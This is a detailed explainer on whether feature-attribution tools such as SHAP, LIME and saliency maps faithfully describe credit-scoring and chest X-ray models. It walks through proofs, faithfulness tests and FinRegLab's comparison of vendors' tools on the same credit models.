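The four-line proof is correct, but it doesn't use correlation. It needs only two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders, even if one of them predicts badly, and it is unsurprising that one fixed list can't match both. The interesting claim is that equally accurate models will differ in this way (the Rashomon effect). Caraker and colleagues prove this for fully interchangeable features, meaning that swapping their columns leaves every statistical pattern in the data unchanged, including the link to the outcome. Swapping the two features inside a model then gives an equally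 accurate model with the attributions swapped.

Caraker and colleagues' argument that training will actually produce both orders also relies on the claim that a trained model almost never gives the two features equal attributions. They call their argument for this claim informal, and the claim conflicts with their own model of boosted trees, in which any two of three interchangeable features tie a third of the time. The argument can probably be fixed, since its conclusion requires only that ties aren't certain.

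Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, has checked the paper's core theorem and about 300 other statements. This is good evidence that the logic is sound, but it can't show that the assumptions fit real models. For instance, the paper's estimates of how unequal the attributions become assume that a feature's attribution is proportional to how often the trees split on it. In the paper's test, the ratio of attribution to number of splits typically varied between models by 35 per cent of its average for the shallowest trees and by about 66 per cent for deep ones. The core theorem doesn't depend on this assumption.

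Some of the broader claims also need caution. The paper, by three independent researchers, says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is wrong because SHAP has both. It also says ranking a correlated pair "reduces to a coin flip". That is true of interchangeable features, but not of correlated features in general. In LendingClub data, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and their order was stable.

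Caraker and colleagues measured how common unstable rankings are by training 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 68 per cent of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than a tenth of the models. Most pairs in such a dataset could still be stable, and a dataset with more features is more likely to have at least one unstable pair. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more.

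The paper calls 68 per cent a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But 20 models can also flag a pair whose true flip rate is below the threshold, so the true figure could be lower or higher. For example, a dataset with 20 independent pairs that each flip 5 per cent of the time would count as unstable about 79 per cent of the time.

In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, 43.2 per cent of the refused applicants got a different top reason depending on which of 25 models the researchers used. Five of the eight features were correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, which makes such changes likely. A real lender would face this problem when it retrains its model or compares it with another, since a model already in use keeps the same ranking of reasons.

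Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of many models and accepting ties. In the toy example, card use and credit history would get 4 points each. This fairly summarizes what the records support, but it misdescribes the lender's formula, which ignores credit history. They also suggest reporting correlated features as a group. Card use and credit history together get 8 points under both formulas, so the group's total doesn't depend on which formula is used, and it is also true of the model that refused the applicant.

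### Large attributions for irrelevant features

A different criticism concerns decisions rather than scores. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) consider sets of facts that guarantee a decision whatever the other features are. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, meaning a set that would no longer guarantee the decision if any fact were removed. The refused applicant's missed payment is a minimal set by itself, because the lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment.

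They describe a decision tree with four yes/no features in which the irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. A simple lending rule has the same effect. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has no guarantor and at least one of three warning signs: a missed payment, high card use or a short credit history. An applicant with no guarantor and no warning signs is accepted. Knowing that she has none of the three signs is enough to predict this, but knowing that she lacks any two of them is not. Whether she has a guarantor is irrelevant, because she would be accepted either way.

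To compute the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all combinations of the missing features as equally likely. The average chance of refusal is then 7 in 16, and the attributions must add up to the drop from that average to zero.

| Fact about the applicant | Relevant? | Shapley value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | no | +26.6 |
| No missed payment | yes | −23.4 |
| Low card use | yes | −23.4 |
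| Long credit history | yes | −23.4 |

A correctly computed Shapley value can be largest for the only feature that is irrelevant to the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can also get a value of exactly zero. Both results establish that such functions exist, but not how common they are among trained models. The first paper leaves their distribution to future research.

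A defender of Shapley values can reply that the 26.6 points measure something real. If nothing else is known about an applicant, learning that she has no guarantor raises her chance of refusal from 43.75 to 87.5 per cent. The feature is irrelevant only once the rest of her file is known, and Shapley values deliberately average over both situations. On this view, the two sides define importance differently, and neither is mistaken.

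Another reply is to keep Shapley's rule but apply it to a different game, as Sundararajan and Najmi's work would allow. In this game, a set of facts is worth 1 if it guarantees acceptance and 0 otherwise. Each of the three clean facts then gets one third, and the missing guarantor gets nothing. This defends Shapley's rule, but much of the criticism still applies to standard SHAP tools, which use average outputs instead. A lender that wants to say which facts guaranteed a decision should compute those facts directly, though Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the logical reasoning this requires can take a lot of computation.

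### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods can also rank a model's features differently even when both are computed correctly. Suppose a model computes 2x + y, and an applicant is 1 unit above the baseline on x and 5 units above it on y. The gradients are 2 for x and 1 for y, so x ranks first, but the Shapley values are 2 for x and 5 for y, so y ranks first. The score is more sensitive to x, but y accounts for more of the difference from the baseline score.

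*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studied how often attribution methods disagree and what people do about it. The study included interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, all of whom used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They counted methods as disagreeing when the top features differed, the features were ranked in a different order or the signs were opposite.

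The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input values. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

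Some of the measures are easy to score well on. For COMPAS, the researchers counted how many of the top five features two methods shared, but the data had only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71 per cent of their features on average.

The pattern of agreement on COMPAS suggests that much of the conflict comes from methods measuring different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, consistently agreed with each other, as did Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, which measure contributions. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

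In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 24 or 25 people (the paper gives both figures) and asked which they would rely on. Participants saw some disagreement in 96 per cent of cases, but the researchers had picked examples with varying levels of agreement, so this isn't an estimate of how often methods conflict. When the explanations disagreed, people chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time when it was an option. In 86 per cent of the responses about resolving disagreements, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

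One of the interviewed data scientists had seen two explanations, one in which bankruptcy made a loan refusal more likely and one in which it made refusal less likely, and felt that only the first made the prediction trustworthy. This is a sensible way to check whether the model has learned something odd, but a poor way to choose between explanations. If the model does treat bankruptcy as a good sign, the user would discard the explanation that revealed the fault.

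*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), based partly on work done at the vendor Arthur, proposes training models partly for agreement between explanation methods, with a setting that controls how much that agreement counts. This could spare users contradictory explanations, but it changes the model to suit the methods, and two methods that agree can both be wrong about what the model would do if an input changed. A developer can also build a model so that its explanations mislead an auditor.

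## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

To know whether an explanation is faithful, a lender has to test it against the model. The five tests below go roughly from least to most demanding.

### Test 1: randomise the model

One way to test an explanation is to replace the network's fitted numbers with random ones and explain the same input again. The randomised network has learned nothing, so the two explanations should differ. In the toy example, random weights might turn the lender's formula into 5 − 3A + 2U + 7H. The refused applicant's Shapley values, measured against a clean file, would then change from 10, 8 and 0 to −3, 2 and 7. A program that always gives short credit history as the reason would produce the same letter for both models, so its letter can't be based on the model.

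*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) ran this test on heatmaps. It randomised image networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided BackProp, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, barely changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided BackProp's map by Grad-CAM's, failed in the same way. The heatmaps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model.

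Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several of the network's layers had been randomized, but its positive and negative values were scrambled almost immediately. The outline survives because the method assigns zero to pixels that match the baseline, whatever the network. Someone running the test should therefore compare the signed values rather than the pictures.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. If a heatmap of a CT scan looks the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit in a network trained on shuffled labels.

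A failure can be misleading, however. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a digit contains only the digit, so heatmaps for a trained network and a random one could both correctly highlight it. They added a second shape to some of the pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided BackProp now highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave a different map for a random one. They give only a handful of example pictures, but these are enough to show that the original failure depended partly on the task.

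*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) adds that randomising a network's upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, a network whose layers also pass their input straight on to later layers, the scores before and after randomising a layer remained correlated. It is therefore worth checking that the model's output has changed before blaming the explanation for an unchanged heatmap.

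Passing the test proves very little. Binder and colleagues show that noise gets an almost perfect result, because two random pictures have nothing in common. LIME and SHAP work only from the model's scores, so they nearly always pass too. The test is most useful for heatmaps and for software that turns attributions into written reasons.

### Test 2: repeat the explanation

The next test is to run the tool on the same input with several random seeds. Caraker and colleagues measure stability as the expected rank correlation between two independent rankings, but a lender may care more about whether the top reason changes. The refused applicant's exact Shapley values are 10 for the missed payment and 8 for card use. If the tool estimated them from 25 random orders, the number Google Cloud suggests, card use would rank first in about 11 per cent of runs. With 50 orders, this would happen in about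 3 per cent.

The next test is to make small changes to the input that leave the score almost the same. If the refused applicant's credit history changes from short to long, the toy model still gives her 23, so the attributions for her missed payment and card use should stay the same. Large swings are a reason to distrust the explanation, but a faithful explanation also has to change if the model starts using different features, as it may when an applicant's income crosses a threshold in a decision tree.

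The program that always gives short credit history as the reason passes the test of running the tool again, because its output never changes. For the same reason, it fails the test of randomising the model. Random noise fails the first test, so using both tests rules out both kinds of faulty explanation. They would still miss a bug that reversed the sign of every attribution.

### Test 3: remove the highest-ranked features

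Removing features catches that kind of bug, because it compares the explanation with what the model does. Two standard measures come from DeYoung and colleagues, who developed them for text. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the cited features are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the cited features are kept, and lower is better. For the refused applicant, whose score is 23, removing a fact means setting it to 0:

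| Fact cited | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only that fact | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 9 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| High card use | 11 | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| Short history | 23 | 0 | 5 | 18 |

The missed payment is the best single reason on both measures, and short history fails both. But the measures can conflict. Suppose two credit bureaus each report the missed payment, and the model computes 5, plus 12 if either report is present, plus 6 for high card use. The score is again 23. Removing one report changes nothing, while removing card use lowers the score by 6, so card use ranks higher on comprehensiveness. One report alone gives a score of 17 and card use alone gives 11, so the report ranks higher on sufficiency.

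Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures and a third, infidelity, can each rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity uses the attributions to predict how much the score will fall when certain features change, then averages the squared errors. Its result depends on which changes the tester picks, as the toy model shows:

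| Removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by Shapley values (10, 8) | Fall predicted by gradients (14, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| High card use | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 18 | 18 | 26 |

If the tester removes one fact at a time, infidelity is 0 for gradients and 16 for Shapley values. If the tester weights all three removals equally, infidelity is 21.3 for gradients and 10.7 for Shapley values. Both results are correct because gradients and Shapley values measure different things.

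The removal should also match what the explanation covers. SHAP values matched interventions on a language model more closely when Xie and Al-Moubayed altered only the last token, to which the values applied, than when they altered every token. An easier check is whether the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline score, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods with this property built in pass trivially.

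For images, testers usually remove features in stages. *Learn to Rank* (2026) removes the most-attributed regions of a photograph first and tracks the network's accuracy, then repeats the test starting with the least-attributed regions. If the heatmap is good, accuracy should fall quickly in the first test and slowly in the second. Text studies can similarly vary the cutoff. El Kacemi and colleagues measured sufficiency at three cutoffs, and their penalty worsened it at all three, so the finding didn't depend on a single arbitrary cutoff.

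A large fall in the score shows that the cited features matter to the output, but not that the number assigned to each feature is right or that the score fell for the reason the tester assumes.

### Altered inputs, and retraining on them

Removing a missed payment in the toy lender example leaves a realistic file, because plenty of real applicants have none. But a photograph with half its patches greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the network may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may respond unpredictably to grey squares.

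Testers can replace the removed parts with noise, a blurred copy or a plausible invented background. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to this choice. One reason is that a test can use the same baseline as a method. If the test turns removed pixels black, removing a pixel that is already black changes nothing, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives such pixels zero attribution by design. Testers should therefore repeat the comparison with at least two kinds of replacement and check whether the order of the methods stays the same.

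Another test is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. The tester removes the highest-ranked features from every example, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy drops. Because of the retraining, the altered inputs resemble the new model's training data.

ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one that needs explaining. If the toy lender removed card use from the records and retrained, the new model could use credit history instead and predict just as well. Card use would then appear unimportant, although the original formula depends on it. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework for a related reason, which is that it changes the model as well as the inputs. Retraining is a reasonable way to find which features carry information that the others lack, but it can't check the reasons for one applicant's refusal.

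### Test 4: plant a shortcut

One way to test an explanation is to add a shortcut to the training data, train a model and check whether the explanation reveals the shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added shortcuts to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each shortcut was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, always attached to a single class. They first checked that the network had learned the shortcut by adding it to clean images and counting how many predictions switched to that class. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 per cent switched, and as sound if fewer than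 10 per cent did. This check matters because an explanation shouldn't reveal a shortcut that the model never learned.

They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the shortcut. On their similarity scale, identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones less than 0.1. These are the results for the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
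|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag whether or not the network used it, so someone who saw a highlighted tag could conclude little from it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the sound network than for the faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who was looking for it.

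A shortcut that nobody suspects is even harder to find. Suppose a clerk at the toy lender stamped a code T on the files of past defaulters, and the model learned to add 30 points for it. For an applicant without the stamp, the attributions against a clean file are still 10, 8 and 0, with nothing for T. Only a stamped file would reveal the problem, and the lender would have to know to look for one.

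Adebayo and colleagues tested this case by comparing the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks on images with no shortcut in them. They conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't alert a user, but their results are less clear. On the hand X-rays, the heatmaps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But the heatmaps of two sound networks might differ as much, and a user with only one network has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this and, by contrast, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

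The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who hadn't been warned about shortcuts, the median for the faulty classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so explanations made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject it. Among those who had been warned, only users of TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user supplies, had a median as low as 2.

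A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it more simply, without a heatmap. The researchers did this at the start, when they added the tag to clean images and counted how many predictions changed.

### Test 5: use a model with known workings

A lender can use the toy formula as a test case by loading it into a vendor's tool, choosing the clean file as the baseline and checking that the attributions come out as 10, 8 and 0. If the tool attributes more to short history than sampling error would explain, it is either faulty or computing conditional values, and the lender needs to know which.

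Yona and Greenfeld's pictures with two objects serve the same purpose for image networks, since a network can name the shape accurately only by using it. They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by one of them. Gradients and Guided BackProp both marked the photograph that determined the label. Results elsewhere have been worse, and Adebayo and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found in 2021 that attribution methods often credited irrelevant features even in simple artificial tasks.

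A known task shows where the evidence is, but not exactly how a trained network combines it. The small formula avoids this problem because every number in it is known. However, it has no hidden layers and only three inputs, so a tool that explains it correctly could still fail on a model with hundreds of correlated features.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists' markings

Nobody knows which parts of an image a medical network should have used, so researchers often compare its heatmaps with doctors' markings. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study that made this comparison for seven heatmap methods and ten conditions. Two radiologists drew the reference markings, and three others marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark. A heatmap counted as a hit if its strongest point fell inside the reference marking.

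Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29.4 per cent below the radiologists', and 65.9 per cent below for lung lesions. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, yet only 35.5 per cent of its heatmaps pointed at them. Either the heatmaps didn't show what the network was using, or the network recognised these patients by something other than the devices. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which.

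This is why agreement with experts measures plausibility. The radiologists marked where the disease was, so if a network relied on a hospital's tag, a faithful heatmap would mark the tag and score badly. An unfaithful heatmap that always outlined the lungs might score well. Disagreement is still a useful warning, as long as the developer then finds out whether the model or the heatmap is at fault.

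*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found a similar gap. Grad-CAM marked the right place for 57.5 per cent of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. Radiologists managed 88.8 per cent. Both networks' heatmaps passed the randomisation test, becoming almost unrelated to the originals once the final layer was randomised.

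They then tested whether a plausible heatmap is a sign that the prediction is right, by measuring how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest. At two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the conditions that the convolutional network reported weren't there. Keeping only the half of the reported conditions whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest reduced this error rate to 50.3 per cent, but keeping the half in which the network was most confident reduced it to 42.1 per cent. At the hospital that supplied the training data, selecting by heatmap raised the error rate slightly, from 63.6 to 64.8 per cent.

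The measure is coarse. The chest fills much of an X-ray, and more than 97 per cent of the convolutional network's heatmaps were concentrated there, so the measure would not have caught a heatmap over the wrong lung. Comparing heatmaps with where each disease normally appears might work better. The study gives a hospital no reason to treat a sensible-looking heatmap as a check on the diagnosis, and Chapagai and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's confidence instead.

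### How the methods rank

No method did best on every test. Guided BackProp failed the original randomisation test but marked planted tags most strongly. It also clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with a blurred copy. Plain gradients passed the randomisation test but did poorly on the blurred images. Grad-CAM also passed the randomisation test and did best on chest X-rays, but Chapagai and colleagues found that it explained their transformer weakly and agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other on that network, but this is not evidence that either was right.

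Recent benchmarks haven't settled how the methods rank. *Learn to Rank* reports that its own method, training a network to produce heatmaps, can match or beat optimising a separate heatmap for each image. But the training objective resembles the removal tests used for scoring. The researchers respond by adding other measures, including overlap with the outlines of objects, but that overlap again measures plausibility. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

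Shanklin and colleagues doubt that there is one correct measure of faithfulness, because "faithful" doesn't specify which claim about the model is being tested. Under their approach, a lender would first decide which claim to make and then choose a test for it. If the lender tells the refused applicant that her missed payment was necessary for the refusal, it should remove the missed payment and see whether the decision changes. If it tells her that the missed payment was enough by itself, it should keep that fact, remove the others and see whether the refusal stands. Both claims pass their tests, but neither result shows that the missed payment was worth exactly 10 points.

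## How vendors' tools performed on the same credit models

FinRegLab, a US non-profit that researches financial technology, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to test vendors' explanation tools on the same credit models. The seven participating vendors were Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI.

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) call their study the only public, independent evaluation of vendors' tools they know of that addresses consumer lending rules. They published a first version in 2022 and an updated one in July 2023. Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and the investment fund Flourish Ventures funded the work.

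### The models and the refused applicants

A credit bureau supplied records of people who had applied for a credit card in the US between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers built four models to predict who would default on a card within two years. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features selected with the lasso. The two complex models, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used all 652 features. The complex models predicted better, with AUCs of 0.871 and 0.860, compared with 0.820 and 0.802 for the simple ones.

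The researchers counted anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 per cent as refused. They randomly selected 3,000 people the XGBoost model would have refused and asked the vendors to name the four features that drove each refusal. They chose four because lenders' refusal notices typically give about that many reasons.

Five of the vendors named drivers. Three ranked features by their raw SHAP values and chose the four with the largest positive values, which raise the predicted risk the most. Another ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign, and the fifth did the same with LIME values. The researchers added four open-source versions of their own, ranking SHAP and LIME values with and without the sign, for a total of nine tools.

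### Lookalikes and altered files

Nobody knows which of a model's 652 features actually led it to refuse credit, so Blattner and colleagues compared the tools with one another and with features picked at random.

The nearest-neighbour test finds the other applicant whose values on the four named features are closest to the refused applicant's. If the model would accept this lookalike, something other than those four features must have affected the decision. With a good tool, the model would therefore accept few of the lookalikes.

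In their perturbation test, the researchers changed the four features in the refused applicant's file and ran the model again. They moved each numeric feature one standard deviation in the favourable direction, as long as it stayed within the range found in the data. A good tool names features whose improvement lowers the predicted risk a lot. The researchers also changed the feature most closely correlated with each of the four, to see whether the tool had picked the right one of the pair.

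The toy lender shows why both tests are useful. Half of its applicants have a missed payment, and high card use always comes with a short credit history. If a tool identifies the missed payment as the driver, the lender refuses every lookalike. If it identifies high card use, half of the lookalikes have no missed payment, so they score 9 and get the loan. Identifying short history gives the same result because the same applicants have both features, so the nearest-neighbour test can't show that the formula ignores history. The perturbation test can, because lowering card use reduces the score from 23 to 11, while lengthening the history leaves it at 23.

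The main version of the perturbation test is imperfect because it flips yes/no features whatever their current value and changes other categories at random, so some changes make the applicant look worse. A stricter version that made only favourable changes gave similar results.

The choice of direction is a bigger concern. Whoever ran a tool reported which direction was favourable for the drivers it identified, but the researchers used SHAP to set the direction for the random and correlated features. The comparison with random features is therefore somewhat unfair to LIME, because a LIME tool that named the right feature but got its direction wrong would do badly.

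### Results

| Ranking | Tools | Complex models: lookalikes accepted | Complex models: applicants accepted after changes | Logistic regression: lookalikes accepted | Logistic regression: applicants accepted after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP | 4 | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| Absolute SHAP | 2 | about 19% | about 7% | about 6% | about 6% |
| LIME | 3 | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

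The study gives averages for all six SHAP tools and for the four raw ones. The absolute SHAP figures are calculated from these averages by subtraction, so rounding could make them wrong by two or three points.

On the complex models, the four tools that ranked features by raw SHAP values clearly did best, and all four beat both the random and the correlated features. LIME did little better than chance, and changing the drivers it identified raised the predicted risk by a percentage point on average. Two of the three LIME tools were the researchers' own, though, so the LIME results are evidence about the method more than about vendors' products.

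With raw SHAP, the models refused 96 per cent of the lookalikes, but improving the four drivers got only 13 per cent of the applicants accepted. Both results can hold because lookalikes who share the four drivers tend to share everything correlated with them too, whereas the altered file keeps its other 648 features unchanged. Many of the 3,000 applicants may also have been far above the 10 per cent threshold. A lender could fairly tell an applicant that people who resemble her on these four points are nearly always refused, but not that improving those points would have got her the card.

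Blattner and colleagues found that the open-source tools did about as well as the vendors' tools. The choice of method mattered more than how each company ran it, so paying for a tool doesn't necessarily get a lender a more faithful account of what drives a model's predictions.

### Why ignoring the sign does harm

Ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions mixes those that raise the predicted risk with those that lower it, so one of the applicant's strengths can appear as a reason for refusing her.

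Suppose the toy lender adds a fourth fact, a long record of mortgage payments, which takes 9 points off the score. It also raises the starting score from 5 to 10 so that nobody's score is negative. An applicant with a missed payment, high card use and a long mortgage record scores 19, which is still above the threshold. Compared with an applicant with none of the four facts, her Shapley values are 10 for the missed payment, 8 for card use and −9 for the mortgage record.

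If the lender wants two drivers, raw ranking picks the missed payment and high card use. Everyone who shares those two facts scores 19 or 28, so the lender refuses them all. Absolute ranking picks the missed payment and the mortgage. Some people who share those two facts have low card use, score 7 and get the loan. Absolute ranking also does worse on the perturbation test. Removing the missed payment and high card use lowers the applicant's score to 1, but removing the missed payment and the mortgage lowers it only to 14, because the mortgage was helping her.

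FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the findings, is vaguer about why some SHAP tools did badly. It suggests that different versions of SHAP and different sampling methods could be responsible. These may well have contributed, but the researchers also sorted one open-source package's output both by raw value and by absolute value. On the complex models, every raw ranking had at most 6 per cent of its lookalikes accepted, while both absolute rankings had at least 15 per cent. The sorting rule is the most likely explanation for a gap that size.

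The pattern is less consistent for the logistic regression. Absolute ranking did slightly better than raw ranking on lookalikes, but changing the drivers identified by one of the two absolute-ranking tools raised the predicted risk by 8 points on average. With only two such tools, it's hard to conclude more.

### Simple models

The study concludes that tools describe simple models more faithfully than complex ones, though often by a small margin. This holds for LIME, whose share of accepted lookalikes fell from 28 per cent on the complex models to 18 per cent on the logistic regression. For raw SHAP, the share instead rose from 4 to 9 per cent, and its four tools ranged from 3 to 17 per cent.

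LIME even beat raw SHAP when the researchers altered the files. Changing the drivers LIME identified lowered the predicted risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for raw SHAP. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME did well here because its linear formula suits a model that is nearly linear. This study therefore gives a lender using logistic regression no strong reason to prefer SHAP.

The vendors also explained models they had built themselves on the same data. Changing the drivers the vendors named got between 11 and 38 per cent of the applicants accepted. Because the models differed, this range is only weak evidence of which explanation tool was better.

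### Agreement before and after grouping

The tools often identified different features as drivers of the same refusal. On the complex models, two raw SHAP tools shared an average of 1.79 of the four drivers, and two LIME tools shared 0.31. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.38 for SHAP and 1.14 for LIME.

Some of this disagreement is trivial. One tool may name payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but a lender would probably describe both to the applicant as late payments. Blattner and colleagues therefore grouped the features and counted two drivers as the same if they fell into the same group. They used three groupings: by type of loan, by kind of information (such as balances or severe delinquency), and by both combined.

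| How the features were grouped (complex models) | Number of groups | Drivers shared by raw SHAP tools | Drivers shared by LIME tools | Expected from random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not grouped | 652 features | 1.79 | 0.31 | almost 0 |
| Loan type and information | 56 | 2.13 | 1.31 | about 0.3 |
| Kind of information | 14 | 2.25 | 1.51 | about 1 |
| Loan type | 4 | 3.10 | 2.41 | more than 2 |

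The last column isn't from the study. It is what two random lists of four would share if every group were equally common.

According to the study's summary, most of the disagreement between the best tools on complex models disappears once related features are grouped. The table supports this only when features are grouped into the four loan types, which are so broad that random lists would also agree on more than half of their drivers. Grouping features by kind of information removed about a fifth of the disagreement between raw SHAP tools.

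The researchers also measured how strongly the drivers from different tools correlated, on a scale from 0 to 100. Pairs of raw SHAP tools averaged 45, compared with 17 for random pairs of features. This suggests that the tools often identified related drivers, but part of the 45 comes from drivers that the tools shared, because identical drivers score 100.

Grouping features before ranking them could help more. Suppose the records of payments 30, 60 and 90 days late each add 3 points to an applicant's score, and high card use adds 5. Card use adds the most of any single feature, but late payments add 9 points as a group and should come first. SHAP values add up, so a lender can total them by group and then pick the top four groups. The study grouped the drivers only after each tool had made its choice. Blattner and colleagues think explaining groups of features is promising, but they didn't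 test it.

The choice of model made even more difference than the choice of tool. The drivers that raw SHAP tools named for the XGBoost model overlapped by only 30 per cent with those for the large neural network, and by 25 per cent with those for the logistic regression. The models may have learned different patterns from the same records, as equally accurate models often do, so the low overlap isn't necessarily a fault in the tools.

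### Suggested paths to approval

In a separate task, the vendors suggested changes that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year. The researchers asked for about four changes per person but let vendors exceed that. They told the vendors which features a person could change in a year and how much those features usually changed.

Some vendors started from the features with the largest SHAP values and tried changes by hand. One looked for a cluster of accepted applicants whose records rejected applicants seemed able to match, and others used search algorithms. The researchers then made the suggested changes in the data and reran the models.

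| Model | Average number of changes suggested | Average share accepted | Lowest and highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 6% and 100% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 28% and 100% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 7% and 98% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 16% and 73% |

The best results had drawbacks. The tool that got 98 per cent of applicants accepted by the XGBoost model suggested 235 changes per person, and the one that got 73 per cent accepted by the large neural network suggested 538. On the logistic regression, one tool got everybody accepted with four changes each, but 52 per cent of those changes fell outside the range the researchers had seen in a year of real records.

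A count of 235 overstates what a person would have to do, since paying off one card can change dozens of features at once. But the vendors had no information about which features move together. One action can also improve one part of a person's file and worsen another, as when someone pays off a card by taking out a personal loan.

The suggested path also differed from the reasons for refusal. For the complex models, a vendor's path typically included only one of the four drivers the same vendor had named, and for more than a third of applicants it included none. Two vendors' paths for the same person usually had nothing in common. The researchers didn't check how often the paths contained closely related features, so some of these differences may be as superficial as the difference between 30-day and 60-day late payments.

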